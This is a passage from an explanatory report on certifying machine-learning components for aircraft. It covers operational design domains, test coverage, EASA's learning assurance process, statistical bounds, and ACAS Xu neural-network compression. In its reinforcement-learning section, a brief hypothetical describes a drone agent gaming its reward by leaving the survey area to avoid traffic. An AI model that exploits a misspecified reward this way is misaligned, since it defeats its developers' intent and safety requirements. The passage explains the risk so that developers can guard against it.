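A domain consists of parameters, each with a range of allowed values. Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into environmental (weather, or the brightness and blur of a camera image), operational (speed, altitude, pitch) and system health (the faults that the system must tolerate).

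Defining a separate range for each parameter allows combinations that cannot occur. The PYCASX domain allows airspeeds from 0 knots and altitudes up to 66,000 feet, so it includes an aeroplane standing still at 66,000 feet. It also includes every latitude and longitude on Earth, although the concept of operations mentions only European airspace. Such combinations do no harm in flight, but they waste tests and make the domain look larger than it is.

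Stating how parameters depend on each other rules out many combinations of values that separate ranges would allow. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents runway images for developing camera-based landing systems, describes the approach as a cone. The aircraft may be up to 3° to either side of the centreline, from 6,000 metres before the runway threshold to 280 metres before it. That allows 314 metres of sideways error at the far end and 15 metres at the near end. With separate ranges for distance and sideways error, the domain would include an aircraft 280 metres from the threshold and 314 metres to one side, which could not land from there. The permitted roll and yaw also vary with distance. EASA expects developers to record such dependencies, but DLR's table format cannot express them.

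A distribution also specifies how often each value occurs. Suppose the sun is low on 10% of approaches and the runway is wet on 20%. A set of 1,000 images could match both figures, with 100 low-sun images and 200 wet-runway images, but contain none that show both. If the two conditions were independent, about 20 images would show both. A developer who checks each parameter separately will not see that the combination is missing.

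The joint distribution, which gives the frequency of each combination of conditions, also affects the average error. Suppose a network misplaces the runway on 5% of approaches with low sun on a wet surface and on 0.1% of all others. If low sun and a wet surface occur together on 0.2% of approaches, the overall error rate is 0.11%. At an airport where they occur together on 4% of approaches, the same network has an error rate of 0.30%, even though the ranges of conditions are the same. This is why *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) bases a model's performance requirements on the joint distribution, which in turn depends on a validated design domain. DLR's tables have a column for distributions, but the team could fill it in only for constants, because nobody had yet collected the data needed for the rest.

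### How much of a domain tests can cover

Suppose a domain has ten parameters and an engineer divides each range into five bins. Each combination of one bin per parameter is a cell, so there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, cells. A simulator that tested one cell per second would finish in 113 days, but flight tests could not cover them all. With twenty parameters, the simulator would need about 3 million years.

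Engineers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of bins, which makes 1,125 value pairs. Each test covers 45 of them, so 50 well-chosen tests are enough.

| What the tests must cover | Number in the domain | Most that 50 tests can cover |
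|---|---|---|
| Each value of each parameter | 50 | 50 (100%) |
| Each pair of values | 1,125 | 1,125 (100%) |
| Each set of three values | 15,000 | 6,000 (40%) |
| Each full cell | 9,765,625 | 50 (0.0005%) |

If a network fails only when low sun, a wet surface and worn runway markings occur together, a pairwise test set will probably miss the failure, because it leaves at least 60% of such triples untested. The tests may also miss a failure inside a bin they cover. For example, a bin may hold sun heights from 0° to 10° when the glare is worst at 3°. Pairwise testing works well for much conventional software, where one or two values are often enough to trigger a fault. There is less reason to expect this of a neural network, because its output depends on all its inputs together.

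A full grid is unworkable even for a network with modest inputs. The network in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) takes 14 flight parameters at 25 moments, half a second apart. That makes 350 numbers, and if each is divided into five bins, the number of cells has 245 digits. Almost all of these cells are impossible, since a helicopter's speed hardly changes in half a second. Any workable measure of coverage has to remove them first.

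EASA expects test data to cover the whole design domain, but no standard method exists for showing that they do. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method. The team, also at DLR, tried it on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system with five variables. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical rate into 32, the seconds until the aircraft are closest into 60 and the system's previous advice into 9, which gives 55,296,000 combinations.

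They first used a single bin for each of two variables, the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical rate, which left 192,000 combinations. Then they removed encounters that could not end in a conflict. If the other aircraft flies level and the aircraft receiving the advice can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, a conflict in *t* seconds is possible only if their altitudes differ by at most 100 + 53.3*t* feet. At 10 seconds, the limit is 633 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

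Finally, they compared these with 1.97 million states from earlier simulations. The data fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, an average of about 300 states per occupied combination. Of the 76,416 combinations that mattered, the data covered 2,001, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so the low figure does not count against VerticalCAS, but it does show that the size of a data set is a poor measure of its coverage. The method also lists the 74,415 missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

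The team's claim that the reduction is conservative, meaning that it discards no combination relevant to safety, is too strong. If both aircraft can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the limit at 10 seconds rises to 1,167 feet, and the lower limit the team used leaves out encounters that could end in a collision. Stefani and colleagues give the rule for this case but did not apply it. Dropping aircraft that are moving apart is also questionable, because a descending aircraft can level off and climb again. Because all previous advice is in one bin, the list cannot show whether anyone has tested encounters in which the system has just told the crew to climb and must now tell them to descend.

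Stefani and colleagues point out that coverage is necessary for safety but not sufficient. A combination counts as covered once it has one data point, whether or not the network gave good advice there.

### Deriving the domain from data

When experts cannot write down the boundaries of a domain, developers can try to infer them from recorded flights. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded state as an anchor point with a bell-shaped curve around it. The curve gives any new state a score from 0 to 1 that falls with distance from the anchor. Curves are wide where recorded states lie close together and narrow around isolated ones. The method combines the scores *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on into an affinity:

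affinity = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)(1 − *a*₃)…

Two anchors with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give an affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A state belongs to the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. The developers choose the threshold using held-out recorded states, so that about 10% of similar states will fall outside the domain. If they know that certain states do not belong, the method shrinks the nearby curves until those states score below a set limit.

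The team tested this on vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance systems whose true domains they knew, using 622,110 and 385,925 anchor points respectively. They then classified a million test states. More than 99% of the states that the method accepted were in the domain, but it accepted only 59% of the in-domain states for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. The 10% setting holds only for states like those recorded, and large parts of the domain were missing from the recordings.

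A simpler method is to take the convex hull, the shape made by stretching a skin tightly around all the recorded points, but the hull also encloses any hole in the data. When the team removed a region from the vertical system's data, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of the test points in that region. The new method accepted 4%, and 0.6% once the developers had marked the region as out of bounds.

A derived domain is therefore conservative about gaps in the records, but it does not separate safe conditions from dangerous ones. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, it shows where data are dense, and unsafe conditions that appear in the records stay inside it. If pilots regularly flew a hazardous approach, the domain would include that approach. The method can also become circular if developers derive the domain from the same data that they use to train and test the network. The data will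 then cover the domain almost automatically, and a reviewer will learn very little about the airspace from the coverage figure. According to the DLR framework, it is unclear whether EASA would accept a domain derived from data at all.

Developers also narrow domains by hand. For the helicopter weight estimator, they may exclude regions where data are sparse or the model performs badly. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off function meant for altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Because there are too few recorded take-offs below sea level, the developers restrict the model to 0 feet and above. Amsterdam's main airport is about 3 metres below sea level, so the aircraft would need another way to perform the function there. Narrowing the domain improves the model's test results, but the aircraft still has to operate in the excluded part.

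### A crane, a wet runway and an aircraft without a transponder

Suppose builders put up a 60-metre crane overnight on the survey drone's route. Context C1 still holds in every detail. Under the DLR framework, which borrows its format from a standard for road vehicles, developers assume that any condition missing from the list has no effect on the system. Leaving out cranes therefore implies that they don't matter, and the framework requires someone to check such assumptions. If the developer includes unmapped structures in the operating conditions, the drone must detect them, and a network that learned to find aircraft may ignore a crane. If the developer excludes them, as the PYCASX team did, the operator must confirm before each flight that the route is clear. The notice about the crane may come too late, and drones in service have hit a crane.

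The wet runway is harder to handle because the problem can arise even when every listed condition is in range. A camera-guided aircraft approaches a west-facing runway an hour before sunset, just after rain. Its design domain lists time of day, rainfall and visibility, and all three are in range, but the sun's reflection hides the runway markings. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that fall inside the domain as written but would fall outside it if the developers had listed another parameter. Here the missing parameters are the sun's direction relative to the runway and the water on the surface.

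Once the developers add these parameters, they can collect such images or exclude the condition, but someone must first suspect that the parameters matter. Even then, the boundary may be in the wrong place. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that limits set for the whole system do not always match limits in the data. The same sun and rain can leave the markings readable on rough asphalt but hide them on smooth concrete.

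The PYCASX domain requires ADS-B on every other aircraft but also includes flights under visual rules. European rules require ADS-B mainly on larger or faster aircraft flying under instrument rules, so a light aircraft may legally lack it. An airliner's transponder, the radio device that answers radar and on most aircraft broadcasts ADS-B reports, may also fail. In either case, PYCASX receives no reports from the other aircraft and gives no warning. The system is then outside its operational domain, but every input to the networks is still inside their design domain because the undetected aircraft produces no input. Checking the networks' inputs therefore cannot reveal the problem, so the safety case has to rely on airspace rules, controllers with radar, or a second sensor such as a camera.

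### What a safety case can claim about an open environment

In an open environment, new kinds of conditions can always appear. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with cars, assumes that nobody can list every possible driving situation. The conditions in low-level airspace are no easier to list. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* adds that developers usually use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. A requirement to specify the domain completely is therefore hardest to meet for the functions that most need learned components.

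The demand is more reasonable for collision avoidance, where a few numbers describe the geometry of an encounter. But even 100% coverage of the VerticalCAS combinations would account for only its five variables, which do not include ice on the wings. Ice may stop an aircraft from climbing as fast as the system assumes. Kaakai and colleagues show how such an omission can be discovered. Their take-off function has an upper speed limit of Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed during take-off. The developers may learn this only when a cargo airline starts using the function, and they must then either bar those aircraft or raise the limit to about Mach 0.5.

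A safety case can claim that the component performs as required within the listed ranges and combinations of conditions. It can also claim that the developers looked for other conditions in specified ways, such as expert review, industry standards and data from similar systems, and that named people or equipment keep the aircraft inside the domain or detect when it leaves. It should not claim that the developers have identified every condition. The hardest claim to support is that unlisted conditions are rare enough or mild enough.

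Flight records can give a rough estimate of how often an aircraft will meet a condition not yet on record. I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance of meeting something new is about equal to the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose engineers review 10,000 landings and find 12 unusual conditions that each occurred once. The chance that the next landing brings a new condition is then about 12 in 10,000. If one in 50 such conditions causes a dangerous error, that is one error in about 42,000 landings, or one in 83,000 flight hours if flights last two hours. This rate is slightly above the customary limit for a major failure condition and about 120 times the limit for a hazardous one.

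The estimate depends on engineers recognising unusual conditions in the records, and they may miss one if the flight ended normally. It also assumes that future flights resemble past ones, so it no longer holds when the operator moves to a new region. A developer who cannot show that new conditions are rare enough has to limit the harm an error can cause, for example by keeping a pilot who can reject the system's output.

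PYCASX relies on this, since its pilots judge whether its advice is safe before following it. EASA (2026) released a new version of its concept paper for comment, which extends to operations with no human present. If PYCASX were used in such operations, its developers would have to show that onboard equipment, instead of a pilot, can detect when the advice is unsafe to follow, even in conditions that nobody listed.

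## Evidence from data, training and model testing

After developers state the conditions in which a learned component must work, they need evidence that it works in them. For hand-written software, much of that evidence comes from tracing each requirement to lines of code and tests, but a trained network has no such trace. In Europe, EASA replaces it with learning assurance, which it defines as planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The finished component must also perform at a stated level, generalise to inputs that were not in its training data, and tolerate disturbed or unusual inputs.

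Learning assurance still involves a trace, but this one consists of records that lead from the installed network back to the training run that produced it, then to the images in that run and the flights that supplied them. Engineers can't point to the weight that makes the survey drone's camera network miss a white glider. If the network misses gliders, though, they may find from the records that only three of 40,000 training images contained one. The trace helps engineers explain errors they already know about. They have to test the network on new data to find out how many others there are.

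### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. They work down the left side from aircraft requirements to code, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger assemblies. EASA adds a V for learning before the V for implementation, which makes a W. EASA worked out this process with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of camera-based flight systems, and the two had investigated every step by May 2021, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*.

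| Step | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Reviewed requirements for the component and its data; the design domain, traced to the system's operational domain |
| Data management | Sources and labels of the data; a record of every change to them; separate training, validation and test sets; checks of their quality |
| Training | Chosen network design and settings; training curves; results on the validation set |
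| Model verification | Results on the test set; tests against requirements; stability and robustness tests; a final description of the model |
| Implementation | A list of every conversion of the model, with its effect on behaviour; ordinary software and hardware assurance records |
| Verification on the target computer | Repeated performance, stability and robustness tests; tests with the real sensors and neighbouring systems |
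| Final check of data and learning | Confirmation that the tests are complete and the test data cover the design domain |

The requirements step continues through the project because later choices create new requirements. Suppose the drone's camera takes images 4,000 pixels wide that span 60 degrees. At 1,200 metres, a glider fuselage 0.7 metres wide covers about two pixels. If the developers combine each block of 4 by 4 pixels into one to save memory, the fuselage shrinks to about half a pixel. EASA lists such merging as routine data preparation, but here it could make the claim that the drone detects traffic at 1,200 metres false. Developers must therefore report any requirement that arises during learning to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

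In the data step, the developers split the data as in AMLAS, into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for comparing designs and settings, and a test set for judging the result. For safety-related uses, EASA expects the test set to share no data point with the other two. A developer using video could meet this requirement and still have a poor test, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points but almost the same picture. Putting all the data from each flight into only one set avoids this problem.

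Before training, developers set acceptable levels for performance and robustness so they cannot later choose whichever measure makes the network look good. They must also show that training is reproducible. If one run produces a network that detects 95% of aircraft and a second run from a different random start produces one that detects 80%, the higher score was partly due to luck.

The test set is most informative the first time it is used. If the network fails on gliders and the developers add glider images to the training data and retrain, they have used the test set to improve the network, so its next score on that set will probably be too high. EASA warns that retraining in response to test results may invalidate the test set, in which case the developers would have to collect a new one. This is expensive when the data come from staged encounters between real aircraft.

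The trained model is implemented through ordinary engineering. DO-178C works well for this step because the final model description is an exact specification, and reviewers can check that the code implements it. But the installed model may differ slightly from the trained one, as with the stop-sign detector, so engineers have to set a tolerance for the difference and repeat the tests. Graphics processors run neural networks quickly, but according to EASA, existing hardware guidance does not cover some of their features, such as processing steps whose timing and order vary.

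EASA's final check, which it calls "verification of verification", includes confirming that the performance tests covered every pair of design-domain parameters. As in the earlier example of pairwise coverage, a network that fails only when three conditions coincide could pass this check.

### Measuring the data and the model

Four properties connect these records to the network's behaviour in flight. Data are complete if they cover the whole design domain, and representative if they contain conditions in the proportions the aircraft will meet. Generalisation is how well the model performs on inputs that were not in its training data. Robustness is how little its output degrades when an input is disturbed or unusual.

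EASA commissioned a two-year research project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) to find ways to measure these properties. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried methods on three tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and reproducing the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

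Engineers can measure completeness by dividing the design domain into cells and counting the data in each, as the DLR team did for VerticalCAS. For images, they can use principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to two or three that preserve most of the variation. They then plot the result and look for empty patches. An expert has to decide whether each empty patch is a condition missing from the data or a combination that never occurs.

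Statistical tests for representativeness check one parameter at a time. If the sun is low on 10% of approaches, about 100 of 1,000 images should show low sun. If only 60 do, the chi-square test squares each difference from the expected count, divides it by that count and adds the results, which gives 40²/100 + 40²/900 = 17.8. Random sampling would produce a value that large less than once in 10,000 tries, so the data are almost certainly unrepresentative. No such test exists for "background", because nobody can list every background an image may have.

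*MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, 2024), the summary of the project's final report, identifies more than fifteen factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data. None of the tools tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all needed expert analysis. The methods gave useful results for tables and images but not for speech. The difficulty is partly one of principle, because an engineer must know a phenomenon's full extent and distribution to measure how completely data cover it.

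Completeness and representativeness can also conflict, since developers have to over-represent rare cases for a network to learn them. Suppose gliders make up 1% of the aircraft that the drone meets, and the network misses 20% of gliders and 2% of other aircraft. In flight it will miss about 2.2% of all aircraft. If the developers raise the share of gliders in the test set to 10%, the measured miss rate rises to 3.8%. Developers can use either set, but they must report gliders separately and weight the results by how often the drone meets each type.

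The average performance targets in MLEAP's own tasks did not separate serious errors from minor ones. The target for damage detection was 95% accuracy, and Belkacem and colleagues point out that its meaning depends on how the 5% of errors are distributed. The tool would be useful to inspectors if the errors all involved small dents, but if they all involved lightning strikes, it would fail on one of the kinds of damage it was meant to find. The speech target, at most 10% of words wrong, counts a lost "please" the same as a lost digit in an altitude.

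EASA distinguishes a network's stability under ordinary input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, from its robustness to adverse conditions, such as snow, inputs from outside the design domain, and inputs constructed to fool it. Engineers can test the network on many disturbed inputs or, in some cases, prove that no disturbance up to a given size changes the output. Belkacem and colleagues found that most such proofs are local. A local proof might show that changing every pixel in one image by up to 1% cannot make the network miss the aircraft in it, but the proof would not cover other images.

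### What 10,000 test samples can establish

EASA asks developers for a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a model may perform in use than in development. The older approach starts from the training data. It uses the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. With *N* training examples, VC dimension *d* and a chance δ that the bound fails, EASA gives the gap as less than

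√[(*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*]

This example uses *d* = 3,151, the number of weights in the small overrun network described earlier, although a neural network's VC dimension is usually higher. With 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is up to 76 percentage points, so a network with no training errors could still be wrong most of the time. With about 250 million examples, the gap would be at most 1.2 points. Networks for images often have millions of weights, and EASA accepts that these bounds are often too loose to use for large models.

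A bound based on test data does not depend on the size of the network. Suppose each test result is either right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality states that, with *n* independent samples, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting that chance to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √[ln(20) / 2*n*]

With 10,000 samples, the margin is √(ln(20)/20,000) ≈ 0.0122, or about 1.2 percentage points. If the network made 20 errors in the test, a rate of 0.2%, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 1.4%.

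That result is useful for many products but far from aviation's targets. Suppose a landing aid has one chance to err per landing, every error causes the failure condition, and flights last two hours. Even if the aid made no errors in the test, a margin of 1.2% means its error rate could be as high as 1.2% per landing, or 0.6% per flight hour. That is about 600 times the customary limit for a major failure condition and 6 million times the limit for a catastrophic one. Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples, so reaching the limit for a major condition would take about 3.7 billion. For a test of 10,000 samples with no failures, a tighter statistical bound lowers the possible error rate to about 0.03% per landing, which is still 15 times the limit for a major condition.

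The calculation also needs several assumptions:

- The samples are independent. If 10,000 frames come from 100 approaches and the network tends to get a whole approach right or wrong, the developers have something closer to 100 samples, and the margin grows to 12 points.
- The samples come from the conditions of actual use, in the right proportions. The bound does not cover an airport with more low sun and wet concrete than the test set.
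- The developers fixed the model before they saw the test results. If they try 20 versions on the same test set and keep the best, the margin rises to 1.7 points. If they adjust each version in response to the last score, even this correction may be too small.
- The labels are correct. If a person overlooked a distant glider while labelling the images, the test counts the network's miss as a success.

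MLEAP tried several published bounds on its three tasks. Belkacem and colleagues report that the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep (many-layered) ones. They also warn that some measures based on weight size correlate negatively with generalisation, so relying on them could lead a developer to pick the worse of two networks. Developers of camera systems are therefore left mostly with test-based bounds, which need large sets of independent test data.

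### Does a good process prove good behaviour?

Tests alone cannot show that a network meets the targets, so confidence has to come partly from how the developers worked. But a team could follow every step of the W-shaped process, keep perfect records and still produce a network that fails to detect gliders. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that the FAA has this concern and thinks the draft international standard, ED-324/ARP6983, emphasises the development process over evaluation of the installed model.

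The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and then give evidence that the deployed system meets them. These are the model's precision on the modelling data, its behaviour inside and outside the design domain, its expected error in use, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. For the drone, the evidence on behaviour would have to cover how the network responds to a crane or a flock of birds, even if the design domain lists neither.

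EASA's process already requires developers to test the finished model on the aircraft's own computer and report its measured performance to the safety assessors. EASA (2026) also argues that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. This is convincing for some errors. For example, a mislabelled glider in the test set makes the score look better than it should, and checking the labels can reveal this even though rerunning the same test cannot. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the approach in the draft they are writing as performance-based, with thresholds and acceptable errors.

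The dispute is therefore mostly about emphasis, but the objection is still serious. Regulators accept process evidence for conventional software too, since nobody tests level A code for a billion hours. But software developed that way has caused few accidents in decades of service. Learning assurance has no comparable record, so nobody knows how much safety its W-shaped process adds beyond what the tests show.

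In practice, regulators limit the consequences of being wrong. EASA will not at first accept any learned component that needs level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes develop a part to a lower level because an independent part backs it up, but EASA allows no such reduction inside a learned component. It admits that current technology may not meet some objectives, and it expects developers who cannot meet them all to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

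The FAA started with an easier case, a small level D neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot, who decides whether to follow them. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, developed the network and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would show compliance, including its design domain, training data and process, and test results. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so its developers can calculate the right answer for any input, whereas developers of a camera network have no formula for the right answer and must pay people to label images.

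### What the rules cover so far

EASA also classifies systems by how they share authority with people.

| Level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1A and 1B | A person decides and acts; the system supplies information (1A) or helps the person choose (1B) |
| 2A and 2B | The system can decide and act, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time |
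| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person monitors it remotely |
| 3B | The system decides and acts with no person involved |

These levels are separate from the design assurance levels because they measure authority, not harm. The Embraer overrun warning would probably be Level 1, since the pilots decide what to do about it. The survey drone would be Level 2 if a remote pilot supervised each avoidance manoeuvre and could cancel it. It would be Level 3 if it had full authority to manoeuvre, even though the network and the possible collision would be the same.

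On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. Its detailed specifications respond to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems at Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

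EASA's guidance now goes further than this proposal. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024, updates the W-shaped process and deals mainly with training on labelled examples. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI (software that reasons with explicit rules). EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August and describes it as the last concept paper in its current plan. Neither issue is law, but applicants can use the guidance to prepare for discussions with the agency.

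ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to give applicants in Europe and North America a common method. Its first issue applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management, but it covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. If the safety assessment requires level A or B, the developer cannot use the standard. It also leaves out information security and human factors, so a developer would need other evidence that pilots understand a warning.

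The standard's publication has been delayed at least twice. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming to publish by the end of that year, and a first ballot had already drawn about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee was planning for June 2026. A later version of the committee's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The delay also affects the European rules, because EASA wanted the standard in time to support them, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

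Regulators have approved systems without waiting for the standard, including the Embraer overrun warning. Case-by-case approval lets them learn from real systems, but another developer can't assume the same evidence will be enough for a different network.

### When the component learns by trial and error

Almost everything in the W assumes labelled data, which reinforcement learning does not have. Instead, a program called an agent chooses actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward, which is a number that depends on what happens next. Training adjusts the agent's network so that it chooses actions that lead to more reward. Developers use this method for air combat and conflict avoidance because nobody can label the correct action at every moment of an encounter.

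A NASA memorandum describes a drone that learned to avoid other drones in a simulator called Fe3. The team based the drone's performance on that of a DJI Phantom 4, a small quadcopter, and let it change only its heading. The drone received some rewards during each flight and others at the end. The training program stored and reused past experiences, partly so that the drone would not forget what it had learned.

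In reinforcement learning, the reward plays much of the role that labels play in supervised learning, and it may not match what the developers want. Suppose an agent loses 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for each second of delay, and an avoidance turn adds 20 seconds of delay. If the chance of a collision is 1%, flying straight on loses an average of 10 points and turning loses 20, so an agent that maximises its reward will fly straight on. It will turn only if the chance is above 2%.

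Raising the penalty to 100,000 points lowers that threshold to 0.02%. The drone will then turn away from a lot of harmless traffic, and some of those turns may create new conflicts. The developers in effect set a safety requirement when they choose the size of a penalty, so the penalty needs the same review as any other requirement. Reviewing the numbers will not reveal every problem, because the agent may find an unforeseen way to earn reward. For example, it may learn to avoid traffic by leaving the survey area if the developers forget to penalise that.

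When an agent learns in a simulator, the simulator produces the training data, so its errors become errors in the data. If simulated drones turn instantly but real ones take a second to respond, two real drones closing at 30 metres per second will be 30 metres closer together when they start to turn than they were in the simulation. The agent's behaviour also affects which situations it trains on. As it gets better at avoiding traffic early, it has fewer close encounters and gets less practice at escaping from them. If several drones learn at the same time, each one has to adapt to others whose behaviour is still changing.

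Parts of the W-shaped development process still apply to reinforcement learning. The system still needs requirements, and engineers can install and check a frozen network in the same way however it was trained. But developers have no labelled test set to hold back, so they have to test the agent on scenarios absent from its training, preferably in a simulator that a different team built. EASA's draft Issue 03 is the first version of its guidance to cover reinforcement learning. SAE International and EUROCAE have left the method to a second issue of their standard, and the study of what that issue would need is due in June 2027.

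In simulation, at one second per encounter, 1,000 processors can run 100 million encounters in just over a day, which reduces Hoeffding's margin from 1.2 percentage points to 0.012. The margin applies only to encounters like those in the simulator. If every simulated intruder holds its course but one real pilot in twenty turns at the last moment, the agent may handle those turns badly, and another 100 million runs of the same simulation would not reveal it.

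## Evidence from simulation and proof: collision avoidance

Simulation can cover far more encounters than flight tests, and a mathematical proof can cover every input in a range. Researchers have tried both on ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the FAA sponsored to succeed TCAS II, the system now mandatory on large airliners. ACAS Xa tells airline pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and can also advise turns. Both methods suit collision avoidance because a few numbers describe an encounter. Engineers can also check a neural network against ACAS X's table of reference answers.

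### How ACAS X computes its advice

Engineers model an encounter between two aircraft as a series of one-second steps. At each step, the system gives advice based on the current state of the aircraft, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next state. Engineers also assign penalties, high for a near collision and low for an alert. Together these form a Markov decision process. A computer then uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the encounter, to find the advice with the lowest expected total penalty for every state.

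Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 5 points for each second of turning. In one state, a second before the aircraft are closest, the chance of a near collision is 3% if the aircraft flies straight and 1% if it turns. The average penalty is 30 points for flying straight and 15 for turning (10 for the collision risk and 5 for the turn), so the table records "turn" and a penalty of 15. A second earlier, flying straight leads to that state 40% of the time and otherwise to safety, for an average penalty of 6. Turning leads to that state only 10% of the time but adds 5 points, for an average of 6.5. The best advice at that point is therefore to fly straight for another second.

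This calculation uses no training examples, although the FAA describes ACAS X's risk models as a product of machine learning. Engineers choose the penalties and the probabilities, and the table is computed from them.

In the ACAS Xu prototype, the table for turns has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing and heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. There are five kinds of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The table holds a score for each kind of advice for each of 120 million combinations of inputs, which makes 600 million numbers.

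### Forty-five networks in place of one table

That table of scores takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers cut its size by a factor of 180. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimated that older aircraft computers could hold about 120 megabytes. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so they trained a neural network to reproduce the scores in 2.4 megabytes.

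The network's best-scoring advice differed from the table's in 2.02% of states. The network was 50 times slower than the table, so the team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Only one runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table. These networks are a research design based on an early prototype. The ACAS Xu standard that RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2020 uses tables.

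An overall error of 2.02% understates the errors in the states that matter most, because most states need no manoeuvre and are easy to learn. Where the table advised a turn, the large network gave the same advice only 90–94% of the time, even though the team had imposed an extra penalty on errors that changed the preferred advice. With an ordinary penalty, agreement was 72–74%.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) tested five of the 45 networks against a lookup table. The networks matched the table on 92–99% of the states where it advised "clear of conflict" but on only 57–70% of those where it advised a turn. This table has about 449 million states, so it is not the one that Julian and colleagues describe, and some of the disagreement may not be compression error.

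### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Disagreement with the table does not always cause a collision. A weak left turn may work as well as a strong one, and the system can correct itself a second later. Engineers simulate whole encounters to find out how much the errors matter.

Analysts use an encounter model to generate realistic encounters for simulation. To build it, they take recorded radar tracks and count how often aircraft at each height and in each type of airspace fly at each speed, climb, descend or turn, and how these change from one second to the next. A program then generates new pairs of flight paths with the same frequencies. Analysts use a separate model for encounters in which a controller may already have intervened, because the two paths then depend on each other.

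The simulator runs each encounter with and without the avoidance system and counts near collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without the system)

Suppose 100,000 simulated encounters produce 2,000 near collisions without the system. With the system, 150 of these still happen, and its manoeuvres cause 30 new ones. The risk ratio is 180/2,000, or 0.09. Chance could move this ratio by about 0.013 either way, so the developers would need more encounters to show convincingly that it is below 0.1.

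Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters, with sensor noise, for the table and several versions of the 45 networks. The table had 1.472 near collisions per 10,000 encounters. The first version of the networks had 1.846, which is 25% more. One cause was a sudden jump in the table's scores that the networks could not reproduce, so the team removed the jump from the training data and added it back to the networks' output. They also trained the networks to allow for adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight. The final version had 1.451 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, although it reversed the direction of its advice slightly more often than the table did.

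If every encounter counted equally, the table had about 1,472 near collisions and the final networks 1,451. Chance could easily produce a difference of 21, so the simulation supports the claim that the networks are about as safe as the table, but not the claim that they are safer.

### The thresholds that standards set

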